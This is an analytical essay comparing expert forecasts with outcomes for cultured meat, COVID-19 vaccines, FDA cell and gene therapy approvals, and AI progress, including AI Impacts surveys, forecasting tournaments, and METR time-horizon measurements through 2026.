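The first sale took place on 19 December 2020, when a private members' club in Singapore served chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. The producer, Eat Just, sold them at a loss. Some forecasts were close to that date. In 2009 Jason Matheny of New Harvest, a non-profit organisation, said that cultured burgers and nuggets could be on sale within ten years, which was about one year too early. Eat Just had promised a first product by the end of 2018 and then, in 2019, a nugget in Asia that same year. The scientist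 Paul Kosnik's forecast was nine years too early. He said in 2006 that a processed meat product was attainable in five years, provided funding was available.

A stricter definition of arrival would make all these errors larger. Memphis Meats hoped to cut production costs to $3 to $4 a pound by 2021, to match supermarket meat. Dullaghan's colleagues tried to order the Singapore nuggets but could not get any.

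Some of the correct predictions were hardly forecasts. Three of the first nine were statements that a product was "at least" some number of years away, and they were right only on a literal reading. A fourth was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell the nugget that week. No correct prediction was for a date more than seven years ahead.

Dullaghan warns that the collection was not systematic and that many of the predictions were vague. The 90 predictions also include only those whose deadlines had passed, which favours early dates. The futurist Anders Sandberg suspected that pessimists seldom make such predictions. Pandemic lockdowns may have delayed laboratory work for some of the later deadlines, but they can't explain why companies failed to deliver products promised for 2018 or 2019.

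A former cultured-meat scientist who commented on the article blamed technical problems that were much harder than most people knew "or would care to admit". If so, the forecasters misjudged the science and the difficulty of manufacturing at a tolerable cost, and their forecasts failed before customers had much chance to refuse the product.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for this record. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* cited the industry's optimism and reported much gloomier forecasts from paid forecasters. Manheim (2025), who evaluated that work, considered the method sound but the framing too pessimistic, partly because it excluded luxury products. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* adds that a unit error probably lowered the estimates. Nobody will know for decades whether the gloomier forecasts were right.

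### COVID-19 vaccines

In the summer of 2020, researchers at McGill University and Carnegie Mellon University asked vaccine specialists when a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28 people answered, with a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines. Twenty worked in Canada and six in the United States. Each gave a best guess, an earliest date and a latest date for three milestones. The table compares the median answers, as listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020), with what happened.

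| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | late spring 2021 |

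All three best guesses were about four months too late. The first two events happened before the median "soonest" date, and the third happened close to it. The errors were much smaller than those for pig organs, but the lead times were also short. The experts expected to wait almost nine months for trial results and got them in a little over four. The first two best guesses would count as failures under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues applied to old technology forecasts.

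McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, made a similar error by a different method. They interviewed experts and fed the answers into a model, which gave a 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of that year. The FDA authorised two vaccines in December 2020. The median was again about four months too late, though a single early arrival doesn't show that the probabilities were badly calibrated. They also expected that making enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff would probably take more than a year after approval. Manufacturers had delivered billions of doses by the end of 2021.

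The McGill team put the same questions to 1,015 Americans and 1,049 Canadians. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) found that the experts' median dates for the first two milestones were one to two and a half months earlier, and therefore more accurate. For the third, lay people were closer by six weeks in the United States and two weeks in Canada. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because people can't forecast a future event for a past date, so wild guesses about a near event are mostly too late. The two groups were also not independent, since the public had been reading what experts told journalists.

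The experts did better at predicting whether the first large trial would fail. Their median probability of failure was 40%, compared with 55% among lay people. The trial succeeded, so the Brier scores for those medians are 0.16 and 0.30. This fits the idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, though one trial is very weak evidence.

Other groups disagreed even about the direction. *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, a 2020 international survey of physicians rather than vaccine developers, found that 23% thought there would never be a useful vaccine. US officials had suggested that a vaccine would be available to the public in early 2021. That was a few months too early, but Kane and colleagues judged it more accurate than the specialists' date.

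The specialists expected this programme to take less than two years, compared with about four for the mumps vaccine, the standard example of quick development. They still underestimated how much time several simultaneous changes would save.

- Developers already had vaccine designs, including messenger RNA, that they could adapt as soon as they knew the genetic sequence of the virus, and earlier work on related coronaviruses told them which protein to target.
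- Governments took over much of the financial risk. *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* records that Moderna received $472 million from the US government as its large trial began in July 2020.
- With that money, companies could overlap trial phases and build up production before they knew whether a vaccine worked.
- The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines protected people.
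- The FDA could grant emergency authorisation without waiting for a full licence application.

Having many candidates also helped. When the experts answered, three vaccines had reached the final phase of testing and another nineteen were in earlier phases. If each of the three independently had a 40% chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail was about 6% (0.4³). The real risk was higher, because a flaw in the shared target could have made several vaccines fail together, but one failed trial would not have stopped the effort.

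### The FDA's forecast of its own approvals

On 15 January 2019, Gottlieb and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological medicines, predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. According to BioProcess International's *Cell and gene therapies FDA expects 10 to 20 approvals per year*, they based this on the treatments then in development. The agency had received more than 800 applications to begin human trials and planned to hire 50 more reviewers. Few forecasters have been better placed, since the FDA sees confidential applications and decides which treatments to approve.

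The FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* lists five cell or gene therapies: Encelto, Zevaskyn, Papzimeos, Itvisma and Waskyra. Itvisma could be excluded because it has the same active ingredient as the older Zolgensma, and a nerve graft that contains no living cells could be added. The total is therefore four, five or six, about half the low end of the predicted range. The shortfall is probably not due to chance. If approvals came at random at an average of ten a year, only about one year in fifteen would have five or fewer.

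The forecast had looked better a year earlier. Marden and Cho (2025) counted eight new products in 2024 and thought the FDA was "poised to meet" its projection. AABB's *CBER Director’s Report Highlights Advances in Cellular and Gene Therapy, Transfusion Medicine* (2025) repeats the agency's own figure of ten approvals for rare diseases in 2024. By that count, the FDA reached the bottom of its projected range a year early, then fell below it. It had approved at least six products by mid-September 2026, so it could still reach ten that year.

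Gottlieb and Marks were right about the direction. Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019) reported 16 approved products at the time of their forecast. The August 2026 list has 53, an average of about five new products a year since then.

Upheaval at the agency may not explain the poor result in 2025 on its own. BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025) describes the loss of more than half the agency's senior leaders, cuts of 3,500 staff and a safety scandal in gene therapy, but it also reports that approvals of new drugs in general were about average over the first nine months.

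Manufacturing was another cause. Kansteiner (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after FDA speed bump, lands 1st gene therapy nod*, reports that one of Ultragenyx's gene therapies had stalled on manufacturing grounds a little over a year before another won approval. The FDA approved the stalled therapy, Fayuvi, in September 2026. Without the manufacturing objection, it might have counted towards 2025. In January 2026, the agency tried to shorten this stage by announcing that it would be more flexible about manufacturing requirements for cell and gene therapies.

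### Where the time went

The cases with usable dates do not all err in the same direction or at the same stage.

| Forecast | Date error | Main source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pig organ transplants (made in 1995, for 1996) | −26 years | science: the human body rejected pig organs |
| General allergy vaccine (1995, for 2000) | −20 years or worse | trials: it did not work in people |
| Cultured processed meat (2006, for 2011) | −9 years | science and manufacturing cost |
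| Ten approvals a year (2019, for 2025) | −1 year or worse, unless 2024 counts | approval and manufacturing |
| Reprogrammed human cells (about 2003, for about 2023) | about +16 years | science: the answer was simpler than expected |
| COVID-19 vaccine for people at highest risk (2020, for spring 2021) | about +4 months | trials, approval and manufacturing overlapped |

This record only partly fits the expectation that experts predict feasibility too late and deployment too early. Thomson's error about reprogramming and the FDA's forecast both fit. But pig organs, reliable gene vectors and cultured meat ran into scientific problems that took longer to solve than their supporters had hoped, while COVID-19 vaccines passed through trials, approval and manufacturing faster than specialists thought likely. These later stages are slow partly because companies normally complete one before paying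 for the next. When governments paid for several at once, experts who relied on the usual pace gave dates that were too late.

### Public promises and treatments that never worked

The cultured-meat record doesn't show that biotechnologists privately believed their dates. Several readers of Dullaghan's article thought that the need to attract investors explained much of the result. Forecasters with less to sell gave dates that were too late. Thomson made his twenty-year estimate in a remark to a new colleague, and the vaccine specialists were answering a research survey. The contrast suggests that motive matters, but it can't prove it, because the vaccine programme was unusual in other ways. Thomson also had nothing to sell when he wrongly assumed that somebody would quickly repeat his monkey work in humans. None of these studies includes both a public and a private date from the same person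 for the same product.

Public promises do not seem to become more cautious after disappointments. Hilberg and colleagues read 176 British and American newspaper articles about gene therapy from 2020 to 2023 and found them overwhelmingly positive, despite failed trials, bankrupt companies and very high prices.

The failed treatments are a more serious problem for the popular view that experts get directions right. At least 20 of the 27 breakthroughs of 1995 had produced no approved treatment 25 years later. For most of the 27, a prediction that they would reach patients would have been wrong about the direction, or at best so early that the date was useless.

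Experts did better with general predictions than with specific ones. Gene therapy now cures or relieves some diseases, although most of the particular treatments that scientists once had hopes for did not work. In 1995 newspapers promised an injection that would make people thin and reported on two candidates, an antibody and the hormone leptin. Neither became an approved treatment for obesity, but injections of a different kind of drug, semaglutide, are now commonly used to treat it. A prediction in 1995 that an injection would one day treat obesity was therefore correct, but it would not have helped an investor choose the right drug.

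## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and what happened

The founders of AI research also made confident public predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. No machine can yet do all the work of a plumber or a nurse, so the date error of Simon's forecast is −42 years or worse. If a generation means thirty years, Minsky's deadline passed in 1997.

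Their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, asking when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all answered twenty years or more, split fairly evenly among twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The middle answer pointed to 2022, 37 years after Simon's deadline. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the middle answer was remarkably accurate if a fluent chatbot counts as having adult intelligence, but too early if the standard is a machine that can hold down any job.

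Michie's poll supports AI Impacts' suspicion that public statements about AI lean towards early dates because optimists make more of them. Quotations from Simon and Minsky are therefore poor evidence of what the field believed.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that academic researchers became much more cautious about predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. If that caution affects their survey answers, the dates they give may now be too late.

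### The AI Impacts surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a later poll in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest-running series is by AI Impacts, which has four times surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the pooled 50% dates from the first three surveys for HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) and for full automation of every occupation.

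| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for HLMI moved by one year, and the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Then, in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months", the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that time. AI Impacts had also widened the sample from two conferences to six venues, which may account for some of the change, but the questions were almost the same.

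The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 medians roughly measures how surprised researchers were. Those who had expected something like ChatGPT by the end of 2022 would have had little reason to change their dates when it came. Changing them was reasonable, but two medians that far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

The surveys mostly sampled different people. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by surveying people from the first survey again. Among these repeat respondents, the pooled date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, and the definition of HLMI had also changed, but their dates had not moved closer despite three years of progress in AI. The pooled forecast for Zhang's whole sample was 2060, almost the same as in 2016 and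 2022.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the predicted dates had moved earlier again.

HLMI has not arrived, so none of these dates can be scored yet. The surveys also included predictions about narrower tasks, many of which can be scored now.

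### The 2016 milestones, scored in 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. For each task, some respondents gave the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be feasible.

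Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked these forecasts six and a half years after the survey. He used the forecasts for five and a half years, because a laboratory might need a year to build something already feasible, and looked at whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

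To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the last probability the experts had stated. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted 10% for any time between those dates. The score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if every wait had been 1.5 times longer and 0.29 if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter. A higher score is worse, so the experts' overall sense of speed was about right.

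The experts were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, hardly worse than the experts. This comparison is hard on the experts, because nobody in 2016 knew the total and Levermore's rounding probably worsened their score. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, but he did this only once. With his rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts therefore knew something about the order, but less than his single shuffle suggests.

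Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics.

Alexander published the other scoring later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He estimated the year in which AI first did each task and compared it with the experts' median date. By his count, six forecasts were too early, six were too late, and a few were exact. He judged the experts correct in predicting that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not. That was the only outcome he found outside their stated range.

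But the ranges were wide. A typical one ran from a 10% chance within five years to a 90% chance within twenty, so any date between 2021 and 2036 fell inside it. Alexander calls the accuracy "mind-boggling", which describes the essay and poker forecasts better than it does the ranges.

### The same milestones, asked again in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts look much worse. According to Alexander, nine tasks had been done earlier than the new respondents expected, and none later. Eight of the nine dates fell outside the experts' range.

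Alexander's nine-to-nil result was partly unavoidable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so when he wrote in 2023, no forecast could yet have proved too early. He could only have found forecasts that were too late, whatever the respondents' real bias. This is another case of censoring, and it may make the 2022 survey look more biased than it is.

The individual errors are harder to excuse, because Alexander's judges agreed that AI had done some of the tasks before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. AI could write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2021, but they expected this in 2025. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not be about something already done. Others may have set a higher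 standard than the judges, since Pluribus had not entered the World Series of Poker.

Neither excuse applies to ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it completed five more tasks, which respondents had expected to be five, four, five, ten and nine years away. The order in which respondents expected AI to complete tasks also correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the order in which it did.

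Alexander suggests that many respondents had no particular year in mind and chose a waiting time that sounded suitable for the task, such as a few years for something easy or fifty for something very hard. If people in 2016 and 2022 both answer "six years" and the event comes in 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, even though both reasoned in the same way. He found that the median milestone date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. Without new information, the date would have stayed the same if respondents had a fixed year in mind, and moved six years later if they had a fixed waiting time in mind.

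The medians support him. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years, which gave 2027. In each survey, transcribing speech, imitating a Taylor Swift song, assembling any Lego set and working out the physics of a virtual world all got the same date, although they have little in common. When about half the tasks share one answer, the survey contains little information about which of them will come first. The round numbers don't prove that people were guessing, though, because someone with a rough belief will also round it off.

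Under the constant-chance model, "ten years" could be a sound answer in both 2016 and 2022 for a task nobody knew how to do, but "five years" could not be a sound answer for a task AI had already done.

### The milestones at the end of 2026

Several of the largest errors concerned mathematics, so they were not yet visible in 2023. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the leading journals in 2066.

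In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that seven of the ten received a passing grade across the four systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. The original milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, so a strict judge could still say it has not been met. Competition problems are much easier than the ones AI has solved, so the Putnam milestone has been reached as well.

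The table compares some of the forecasts with Alexander's dates and, in the last two rows, with these later results.

| Task | Done | 2016 median (date error) | 2022 median (date error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 (0) | 2027 (+8) |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 (+5) | 2025 (+4) |
| Sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 (−1) | 2027 (+5) |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 (+4) | 2031 (+9) |
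| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 (+4) | 2032 (+10) |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 (0) | 2025 (+2) |
| Match top Putnam competitors | by 2026 | 2051 (+25 or more) | 2027 (+1 or more) |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 (+40) | 2037 (+11) |

The 2022 respondents predicted most language tasks less accurately than those in the first survey, but mathematics much more accurately. Their forecast dates were 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 29 years earlier for theorem-proving.

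The forty-year error is also less serious than it sounds. The 2016 respondents gave theorem-proving a 10% chance of being feasible by 2026, and even a careful forecaster will see one in ten such events happen by the date given a 10% chance. The Putnam forecast is harder to defend, because the respondents put even the 10% date in 2031.

Interpolating between the probabilities that respondents stated gives an expected total of 18 or 19 tasks from the whole list by the end of 2026. AI has done at least 13, counting the 11 that Alexander had accepted by 2023 and the two in mathematics. It has probably done several others, such as translating as well as a bilingual person. If five or six of the remaining 19 are now feasible, the 2016 respondents were right about the total again.

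The pattern looks like Amara's law. Some tasks that the respondents expected within about six years, including laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds, took longer, while the most distant dates in mathematics were far too late. But a forecast for 2066 can't be shown to be too early until 2066 has passed, so any distant forecast that can already be scored must have been too late. The type of task could also explain the pattern. The near dates were mostly for games and robots, where AI progressed more slowly than expected, and the distant ones were for reasoning.

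Forecasts from the 2023 survey are also starting to look too late. Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that processes payments from scratch, and could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents now complete jobs of this size, so AI seems to have become capable of both tasks about two years before 2028.

### The Millennium Prize problems

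The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. The other six suited forecasting because everyone agreed that they were extremely hard, and a proof is easier to recognise than human-level intelligence. Three groups predicted when AI would solve one of them, but they answered differently worded questions.

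Respondents to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of specialists a related question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

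The third forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Its question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" to settle a problem, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median prediction was December 2035.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | solve an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 |
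| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | settle one independently, with journal publication | December 2035 |

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the differences in dates. Anything that satisfies the Metaculus question also satisfies the other two, so Metaculus should have had the latest date, but it had the earliest. The panel's question was easier because a human mathematician could do much of the work, yet a straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% only in about 2037. AI Impacts' respondents could count other hard problems as well, and they gave the latest date.

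In January 2025, a few weeks after the AI Impacts survey, the Metaculus median was December 2033, twenty years earlier than the researchers' date, so the timing of the questions can't explain the gap either. But the two groups of forecasters were different. Metaculus users choose the questions that interest them, while AI Impacts' respondents were working through a long questionnaire. Some of those respondents also gave probabilities for fixed years, which tends to produce later dates.

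The Metaculus forecast is not strong evidence of its users' skill, since it came from only 14 people in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026. Between those dates, the median predicted date slipped by two years and the estimated chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%, even though AI was improving quickly at mathematics.

In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining unsolved math problems as just as far out of reach for AI as for humans. OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, though Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, thought it might succeed with more computing power.

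In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of primes. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey had expected the first such result to take about thirty years, but it took 21 months, about 28 years sooner than predicted.

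The panel's median forecasts of 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The panel was right that AI would probably do this within fifteen years, but it badly underestimated the chance of it happening in the next two or three. The Metaculus question stays open until a journal publishes a proof. If that happens in 2027, its median forecast of December 2035 will have been eight years too late.

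Metaculus' question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* did not involve a date. By December 2024, 223 people had answered it, and their pooled forecast was 40%, so they thought humans were slightly more likely to solve the next problem. That was wrong, but a much smaller mistake than expecting to wait until 2054. The two forecasts are compatible, because someone could expect neither humans nor AI to solve another problem for decades.

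Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AI might soon match humans across the board, was also far too cautious. He put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. In the threshold model, this means he set the threshold too high. He names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Todd says the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

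Together, the Millennium, Putnam and theorem-proving forecasts show that AI researchers greatly underestimated how quickly AI would become good at mathematics. The Millennium forecast alone does not show that their dates are always too late, because people discuss it for how dramatically it failed, just as they remember Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away. The Angry Birds forecast was too early, but it has no million-dollar prize to draw attention to it.

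### Who answers, and what they know

Between 79% and 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its first three surveys did not answer. A reader of Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about the dangers of AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked for this and found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences in career or background, but less so about differences in opinion, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who never replied. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, perhaps partly because AI Impacts had described it too briefly.

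*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the concern that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the predicted dates too early. But the largest errors found so far were predictions that were too late, so if optimists were overrepresented, the field as a whole must have been even further off about mathematics.

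The respondents may not be experts on the subject of the survey. AI Impacts selects people who have published at a leading conference. Alexander points out that many of them made their names with a new computer-vision program or a better robot arm, and might never have thought about when machines would do every human job. The pace of the field depends on spending, chips and what happens when someone trains a much larger model, and a specialist in one method may know no more about these than a well-read outsider.

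Even people close to the largest models have been surprised. Stephanie Chan, an AI company employee, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for ways to control the speed of AI development. She wrote that after a decade in the field she was still "surprised again and again" by how fast it moved, however often she updated her predictions. If her updates had been large enough, progress should sometimes have been slower than she expected. This is one person's account, written in support of a public appeal, but it describes the same error as the Millennium forecasts.

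Academic habits may also contribute to errors in timing. In a first-hand account of an October 2026 meeting on AI safety, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that academics were still more reluctant to speculate than other participants. Yet it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI could not do in the near future. Some expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but seemed to live as before.

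In the Millennium case, the only direct comparison suggests that expertise made little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to superforecasters, who are generalists with proven records, and to members of the public. Both groups' forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 were broadly similar to the experts'.

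## AI forecasting panels and tournaments since 2022

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for dates that were mostly decades away, so few of their answers can be scored yet. Organisers of tournaments and panels recruit fewer people and ask each to do more work. They pose many questions, often about the next few years, and grade the forecasters when the outcomes are known.

An answer to "How good will AI become at mathematics?" can't be graded, so organisers ask for the highest score an AI system will have reached on a specific test by a specific date. Forecasters reply with probabilities or ranges. The organisers also put the same questions to other groups, such as superforecasters or members of the public. AI Impacts surveyed only researchers, so its data can't be used to test whether experts are worse at dates than other people.

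*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that a panel with the same members can track how individuals change their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has done this. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes can't come from sampling different people, though some of the shift between two AI Impacts surveys might.

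### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They discussed their forecasts in groups and could then revise them. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded some participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

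By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
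|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were better than the forecasters had expected, which suggests that they had misjudged the general pace of progress, although giving a low probability to something that then happens is not in itself a mistake. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent evidence of a misjudgment. The forecasters also finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

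Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

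The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical scores. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This counts against the claim that experts are worse at dates than skilled generalists, although average scores can be equal even when experts do better in one field and generalists in another.

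Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour simple rules, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have dated an AI breakthrough better. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

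A good overall record can also hide errors in particular fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

AI systems may become another group to compare with domain experts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that language models had probably matched skilled humans on one forecasting test by July 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster, had doubted a year earlier that they were suited to this work.

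### The expert panel's benchmark forecasts

Several forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every month, already look far too low.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most members expected less. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025, already above most members' forecasts for the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

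In late 2025, experts also forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The median forecast for that score was therefore about five years too late.

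However, a reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, but none had solved more than one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. Luck might explain some of the jump, but it is unlikely to explain the 53% that Todd gives as the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

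### Time horizons

The panel also forecasts the time horizon of AI systems, a measure based on how long tasks take human experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long experts need for each. AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a system would succeed a given share of the time. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the system succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, though the system itself may finish them in minutes.

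A simple version of the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and H is twelve hours, the 80% horizon is three hours. The same system can therefore have very different horizons depending on the success rate required, and neither figure tells an employer whether it can do a whole job.

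When the panel began its spring 2026 survey on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

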